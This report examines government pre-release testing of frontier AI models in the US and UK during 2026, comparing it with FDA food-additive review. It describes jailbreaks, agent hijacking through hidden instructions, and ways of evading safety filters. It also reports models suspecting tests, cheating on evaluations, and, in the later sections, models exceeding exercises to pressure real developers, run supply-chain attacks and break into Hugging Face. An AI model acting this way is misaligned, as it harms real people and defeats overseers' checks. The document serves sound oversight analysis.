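In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, but they did not promise to give a model to a government. That autumn Britain and the United States created bodies that could receive models. Britain founded UK AISI in November, when it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park where several developers backed government testing before release. The US institute that became CAISI grew out of Biden's executive order of October 2023. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it.

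Biden's order also came close to compulsory notification by requiring developers of the largest models to report their own safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Ropes & Gray, 2026), but the voluntary agreements remained in place.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of those agreements in August 2024. Each company's memorandum of understanding gave the US institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.) The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally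 binding, so either company could presumably have stopped supplying models without being sued.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. News reports differ on which partnerships it meant. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* treats the deals with those three companies as the renegotiated ones. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more likely because theirs were the agreements it had already announced. The agreements then covered five developers. Meta had not signed one, and the White House was still pressing it to do so in late June, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

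NIST described the purpose of testing differently in its two announcements. In 2024 it wrote about safety risks, ways to mitigate them and work with the British. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* emphasizes national security and understanding "the state of international AI competition", and does not mention Britain. Product improvements are still among the aims, but NIST now calls them voluntary. The testers may be doing much the same work as before, but the stated purpose is now to serve a government that wants to know what the models can do, rather than a public worried about unsafe models.

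Microsoft signed with UK AISI at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the American and British agreements as joint work to test its frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce national security and large-scale public safety risks. According to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft and CAISI will study unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways the systems fail, and will develop shared datasets and methods. Microsoft will collaborate with UK AISI on research. Both agreements sound more like research partnerships than inspections.

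The most recent promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, covers internal controls and independent private audits, not government testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

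### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second American route for testing models before release, run largely by the security agencies. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for government review. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that Trump meant to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The signed order allows 30 days and is otherwise almost identical. Anthropic welcomed it as an important step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right".

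The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things. The first was to develop a classified set of tests for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, along with a threshold. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department has a consulting role in designing the process, through NIST, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director must consult about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI.

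The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would let a developer ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The order presents those partners as a way to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get this kind of help.

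The order counts its period of up to 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports get this timing wrong. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, for instance, described a framework for evaluating models "before they are released to the public". If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, government testers could start on 30 January, three months before the public release. But the order sets no minimum period, so access from 28 February would also fit the text.

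The order gives the government access to a model before selected companies get it, and sets no interval between those companies' access and the public's. The usual version makes the government's window look like a last check before public release. The order also leaves unclear what happens when a developer skips trusted partners and releases a model to everyone at once. The framework may settle that, but the White House would not disclose its contents when it announced in August that the framework was finished (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

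*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy paper by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret, since published tests would show foreign governments what the NSA worries about and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But neither reason requires the same agency to write the tests and judge the results. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

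### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore creates no equivalent of the approval that a food additive needs. A developer can decline to take part and still release its model, and the order itself sets no penalty for doing so.

However, the disclaimer covers only the powers in that section. Section 5 preserves federal agencies' authority under other laws, and the government used some of that authority ten days later. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, citing national security, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. DiMolfetta's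 *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) explains that the order was an export control. It was separate from the voluntary framework, which did not yet exist. In food-law terms the order was post-market action, and it came very quickly compared with the FDA's declaration that tara flour was not GRAS, which took almost 23 months after the recall.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration also delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer before approving it. Executive Order 14409 gives the government no power to approve models, so OpenAI presumably waited because it had agreed to, or because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Ropes & Gray expect pressure to build gradually as well, because voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become a standard of care, and a company that stays out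 may then face reputational risk.

### One model, step by step

A US developer with a CAISI agreement might discover that a model it is training is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

The developer starts the process, as a food company does when it sends a GRAS notice. Under the 2024 memoranda, it would offer CAISI any major new model, but NIST has not published a definition of "major" or a deadline for coming forward. To use the NSA's route, the developer would have to ask whether its model was covered, because the threshold is classified. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it. A food company, by contrast, can read the GRAS standard before deciding whether its ingredient passes. A developer that honestly thinks its model is unremarkable may never ask, and the order gives the NSA no power to ask first.

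The developer then supplies a version of the model. CAISI says that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need this access because a model trained to refuse requests for hacking help will score badly on a hacking test even if it is capable of helping, and outsiders who later get round the refusals could use that capability. A thorough evaluation also tests the model with its safeguards on, to measure how hard the refusals are to defeat. The rules on when a developer may decline to provide a model without safeguards are not public. No public rule requires the version tested to match the version released, so a developer that keeps training after the test could release a more capable model than the government saw. In a GRAS notice, by contrast, the company has to specify the substance and how it makes it.

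CAISI tests for cyber, biological and chemical risk, according to HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* (2026). Broadly, the cyber tests measure how much a model could help an attacker break into computers, and the biological and chemical tests measure how much it could help someone make a weapon. The NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with a dangerous virus would not be a covered frontier model, even if CAISI found it alarming. The results that would count as too dangerous are not public for any of the three risks.

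Some of this testing may take place in classified facilities, where testers can use secret knowledge about weapons or vulnerabilities that they could not share with the developer's staff. Nextgov/FCW reports that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST says only that the agreements support such testing.

How long CAISI keeps access to a model is not public. The executive order sets a maximum of 30 days, but only for covered models under the separate framework. The FDA can take up to 270 days to review a GRAS notice, although its reviewers mostly read studies that others have completed. CAISI can also assess a model after release, so it may test the model again even if the developer allows only a short first test.

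CAISI gives the developer feedback from the testing. Evaluators from across the government may also take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts whom CAISI convenes from several agencies. Under the order, the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The rules on what a developer is told and which officials see the full results are not public. CAISI used to publish some assessments, but the administration stopped this in June, Transformer reports.

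After the tests, the developer decides what to do. Neither NIST's announcements nor the executive order requires it to fix a problem, delay the release or even reply. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. The agreements may contain promises about responding to findings, but any such terms are not public. An insufficient-basis letter from the FDA is not binding either, but customers can read it.

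A cautious developer also takes a risk by taking part, because it would be giving outsiders its most valuable unreleased product, perhaps with the safeguards off. The order provides for "appropriate" protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insiders who might leak or steal the model. Under section 5(c), however, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that wants protection it can enforce needs a separate agreement. Ropes & Gray advise companies to examine those terms closely before joining. They add that foreign developers may run into trouble at home if they submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

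### The British arrangements

UK AISI also relies on developers' consent. It has no direct regulatory powers, Transformer notes, and has a memorandum with CAISI on sharing research and model testing. It has evidently had access to major American models, because OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. But its terms of access are even less public than CAISI's. There is no announced equivalent of the order's 30 days, and no public rule on which models a developer should offer.

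UK AISI also depends on foreign companies for access to models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the two companies would not give the institute access to their new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

The table compares the terms of the two American routes with those of the British one. "Not public" marks a term that neither the governments nor the developers have announced.

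| Term | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements; the 2024 memoranda were not binding | Voluntary framework; no licensing or preclearance | Voluntary; no direct regulatory powers |
| Developers taking part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Not public | Microsoft has an agreement; OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied models |
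| What triggers a test | A "major" new model; definition not public | Developer asks whether its model is covered; threshold classified | Not public |
| Version supplied | Often with safeguards reduced or removed; other rules not public | Not public | Not public |
| Risks tested | Cyber, biological, chemical | Cyber only | National security and public safety risks, including cyberattacks |
| Length of access | Not public | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Not public |
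| Who gets the findings | Developer and government experts; detailed rules not public | Agencies; developers "as appropriate" | Developer; other recipients not public |
| Duty to act on findings | None announced | None | None announced |
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Not public | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Not public | More than 100 technical staff |

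### What the testers can afford

The two published figures for CAISI's budget are compatible. ABC News reports $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer reports about $15 million for this year because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years, and it puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that total. Both comparisons imply roughly the same budget for UK AISI, about $80 million by the first and $90 million by the second.

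By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The figure does not show how thorough the tests were, and it seems to combine tests done before release with assessments done afterwards.

CAISI has technical expertise but has struggled to keep a director. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director four days after he started in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director.

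The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost an estimated $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI currently gets $15 million, less than a quarter of the lowest annual figure. The estimate comes from advocates of a bigger centre, but UK AISI's budget falls within the annual range, which suggests that the lower end is realistic.

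Congress has considered smaller increases. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but it had little chance of passing this Congress when Transformer reported on it. A second bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most a House spending ceiling allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that with that money the centre could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

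## What has government testing of AI found and changed?

Government testers have found flaws that developers then fixed, and in one well-documented case their results supported a developer's own rating of how dangerous its model was. There is no public case of a government test delaying or stopping a release, although the US government restricted models from two companies in June 2026. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, but the evidence on whether testing made any model safer is in what developers did afterwards, not in that total or CAISI's count of evaluations.

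### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes published their first joint results in late 2024, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then for OpenAI's o1. They gave both models tasks in biology, hacking and software development, and compared their scores with earlier models' scores. They also tested Claude's safeguards. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and usually got answers that Claude should have withheld.

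The clearest result for o1 was in hacking. The American institute tested it on 40 publicly available security challenges, and it solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

The institutes tested both models before release, but the public learned the results afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the institutes reported on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes reported on 18 December. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the model they tested only as "a version of" o1. OpenAI used the same phrase in its own safety report on o1, so readers cannot tell how closely the tested model matched the one on sale. OpenAI also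 left the institutes' results out of its report.

Neither institute reported that a company had changed its model or launch date in response to the tests. But the tests showed for the first time that two governments could get access to an unreleased model, agree on methods and publish numbers. The institutes still work together. According to UK AISI's list of its published work, they jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

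### Flaws that developers fixed

In September 2025 CAISI, UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all published accounts of flaws that government testers had found.

OpenAI described two security holes that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought its other defences made the holes useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers combined the holes with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

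According to OpenAI, CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked but did this testing on the released product. The best-documented fix from American government testing therefore came after release. The fix was still valuable, since a company can repair an online service much faster than a food maker can recall a frozen meal, but it is not evidence that testing before release catches such flaws.

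UK AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes or retrained filters. Government testers also defeated an early version of Anthropic's filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They then developed a more general jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the filters by disguising them. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring its safeguards rather than blocking that one attack.

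These are the companies' own descriptions, and a company has an incentive to publicise a flaw it fixed quickly and keep quiet about one it left alone. But the claims are specific, and the government testers published accounts of the same collaborations. In the GRAS system, companies similarly send amendments when FDA reviewers ask about gaps. In both systems, a cooperative company gets free expert criticism and a better product.

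SecureBio, a private non-profit that works on biological risks, has published a more exact before-and-after record. It got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and tested several variants, including one with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, so that only the model's own training could make it refuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the corresponding variant refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

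The variants with full safeguards had always refused these requests, so OpenAI had repaired a backup safeguard, and ordinary users might never have noticed the flaw. Still, outside testers found a problem before release, OpenAI changed the model, and the testers checked the change, all within two weeks. No government case has a public timeline this complete.

### A network with no planted way in

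UK AISI's test of the same model measured what it could do. The institute uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must attack by itself, planning many steps and recovering from failures. Its hardest is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

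In earlier ranges, the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. It left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way through that the designers did not know existed. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs in which the model succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
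| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A fault in the institute's own infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines used the figures from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are a fairer guide. Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave some uncertainty, because a model that succeeded only 80% of the time would have a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

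The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments and building their own tools. This struck UK AISI, which had not seen models do so in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, though a smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in.

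The last advantage came from a setup error, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a well-secured network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

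Comparison with earlier models is harder than the table suggests. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. UK AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Going from three of ten attempts on an easy network to twelve of twelve on a hard one in seven months is plainly rapid progress, but UK AISI cannot put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed on the same network, which allows a direct comparison, though UK AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different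 prompts.

One of the two successful models was tested before its public release, and the other probably after. Constantin reports that the runs with GPT-6.2 Astra took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released, and the public release came four days later. UK AISI has not given dates for the runs with GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale by early September. The institute built Zero Energy after its April test of Mythos Preview and spent five months on it, so those runs probably came after GPT-6 Astra's release.

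### A risk rating confirmed

OpenAI rates its models by how much harm they could enable, and "Critical" is the top level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, based on its own preliminary tests. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it rated the model Critical.

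UK AISI concluded that its results supported the Critical rating for both models, particularly the second criterion. Confirmation by a body that OpenAI does not pay is useful, since customers and governments otherwise have only the company's word. But OpenAI had already given both models the worst possible rating. The system would face a harder test if a developer rated its model as fairly safe and a government tester publicly disagreed. Something like this happens in food review when the FDA sends an insufficient-basis letter, though it has almost stopped sending them.

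According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that, after UK AISI's test, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The timing is consistent with the test having led to the safeguards, but OpenAI had been strengthening its defences since August because of its own results, and would have needed strong ones for a model it rated Critical whatever UK AISI found.

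### Models that suspect a test

If a model breaks into a network during a test, testers know it has that ability, but good behavior in a test shows only how the model behaved on that occasion. If the model detected signs of a test, it may behave differently when it detects none.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developer intends, rather than how capable it is, for instance by giving it a chance to deceive someone.

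Other figures are much lower because they measure different things. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. It found such cases in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures therefore don't show a trend, although Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.2 with its predecessors does show an increase.

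A model may also consider that a test is possible without behaving better because of it. cheema objects that Anthropic published how often the model was aware of being tested but little about how awareness changed its behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that information, a tester cannot correct the results. The 96% would matter little if awareness made no difference, but if it made a large difference, a clean result would be very weak evidence about the released model. Apollo Research (2026), a private testing organisation, adds that the problem may become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding what they have noticed.

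UK AISI has seen a model behave badly while reasoning that its victims were not real. In July 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos 5, the institute gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

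The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think the test is fake. That seems right, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is still dangerous.

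Good behaviour in these tests is harder to trust. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Food toxicology does not have this problem, because the rats that ate Impossible Foods' protein could not have altered their livers to influence the result.

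Capability tests are less affected, but they can still mislead. A model could look safer than it is by deliberately doing badly, or it could do well by cheating. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The first problem casts little doubt on the Zero Energy result, since no model can fake a success by underperforming, but it does make GPT-5.6 Sol's failure less conclusive.

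Because of the July incident, the institute stopped providing internet access as standard in its own cyber tests. Access was off throughout the Zero Energy runs.

### Has a test ever delayed or stopped a release?

The nearest case is GPT-5.6. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shown the US government the models' capabilities before launch, and that it would start with a limited preview for a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. TechSpot traced the request to concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. About 20 organisations took part in the preview, all with government approval, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Next Web (2026) called it the first American launch of a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the preview would delay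 the full release. General release followed in July, so the delay was between a few days and five weeks.

A government therefore delayed a release, at least in part. But neither OpenAI nor the administration gave a test result as the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI linked the staged launch to the executive order of 2 June, whose framework did not yet exist. OpenAI's own tests had also put Sol below the Critical level, because the model found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. If the government had chosen which models to hold back based on measured danger, it would probably have been more cautious about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical and which reached the public four days after UK AISI's runs ended.

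The export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks earlier was harsher, but it doesn't qualify either, because the models were already on the market. It was also reportedly a response to work by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, rather than to a CAISI finding. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the order might rest on a "misunderstanding" about the model's security flaws, but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law. The government eased the order in stages, and from 26 June let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations.

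Developers have stopped their own releases. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra under its safety protocols about a month before launching it, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back the next version in September because it fell short on safety. These are the strongest signs that tests of some kind can delay a valuable product, but OpenAI attributed its concern about GPT-6 Astra to its own evaluations and has not credited a government tester with either decision.

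UK AISI had worrying results on GPT-6 Astra before its release. It ran simulated exercises with the model's cyber filters off and looked for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported that the model made such attacks in 29.2% of simulations, a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model went on sale. The finding evidently did not keep the model off the market. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the released product was much safer than the tested one, because the filters that the testers had turned off exist to block this activity.

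A government test may have delayed a release without the developer saying so. A developer that got bad results from CAISI could postpone its launch by a month and blame ordinary engineering problems, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The FDA's public inventory shows when a food company abandons a GRAS notice, but no such inventory exists for AI models that developers submitted for testing and then held back.

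## Can an AI developer skip, limit or leave a government test?

An American AI developer can legally skip, limit or leave a government test. In July 2026 the Trump administration ended the restrictions it had asked OpenAI to accept on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after announcing its limited preview. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an article on the release, a White House official disputed that this amounted to clearance, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

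That describes the law accurately but leaves out the pressure on developers. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI accepted it anyway, two weeks after the government's export-control order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A large developer thinking of skipping a test has to consider what else the government could do to it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime".

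### Who falls outside the American framework

On 4 August 2026 officials showed a few leading companies the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. They did not publish it, so its contents are known only from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* reports that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk, and Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

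The executive order based coverage on a model's measured cyber capabilities. If the reports are right, the framework adds conditions that have little to do with how dangerous a model is. The "state of the art" also changes over time, so a smaller company might match GPT-6 Astra in 2027, when the leading models are much better, and fall outside the framework even though its model could still break into a hardened network.

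There is a reasonable case for concentrating tests on the leading developers, since testers are scarce and a model that trails those already on sale gives attackers fewer new capabilities. But if a smaller company's safeguards are much weaker than the leaders', its model could be more useful to an attacker, even with lower test scores.

Some companies may also stay out because they know too little about the review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry worry that firms the White House did not brief will stay out for this reason.

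### Open-weight and Chinese models

The framework excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

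Including them would probably have changed little. The framework is voluntary, and a Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. In practice, American and British testers have to wait until a Chinese model is available for public download. CAISI and UK AISI have jointly assessed one Moonshot model, Kimi K3.

Testers who download a model don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't end the test or limit its length. The testers can also remove the model's refusals themselves, and they know they are testing the version the public has. However, the results come too late to affect the release. If the testers find something alarming, a government can warn people and strengthen its defences, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

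The exclusion matters more for American developers of open-weight models, who might have volunteered. A test before release is most useful to them, because they can't fix a model that people have already downloaded. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model. Some also fear that customers will turn to closed models that look "government-approved". These developers could still approach CAISI, whose agreements are separate from the framework and whose announced terms don't exclude open-weight models.

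### Models that never leave the company

The framework ties its review period to a release, so testers may never see a model that a company uses only internally. In a Brennan Center for Justice paper, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

Such models can already cause harm outside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Nolan reports that an unreleased model was involved. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating the unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, they used these notes to share partial attacks and divide up the work. A government test timed to the model's release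 would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

The framework puts some limits on internal use. During the review, which could last up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit employees' access. But the developer may have been using the model for months by then. The restriction also gives developers a reason to submit models late and for as short a time as possible, since engineers who rely on the newest model would lose some or all of their access during the review.

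For now, the public depends on what companies choose to report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. These cover any internal model that Anthropic decides could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and must cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If a model qualifies between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish a discussion of it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the company's review before internal deployment. This disclosure is useful, but Anthropic decides which models qualify, and the 30 days start only once it has decided.

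### Releases that government testers missed

No government publishes a list of the models it tested before release, so the public learns of missed tests mainly from journalists or the testers. The clearest cases are from September 2026, and all involve UK AISI.

At the start of that month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to a restricted group of users. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had not given the model to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and the company was working with the US government to widen access. That restriction did not fully explain the decision, because UK AISI is a tester rather than a customer and had examined Anthropic's earlier models before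 their release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

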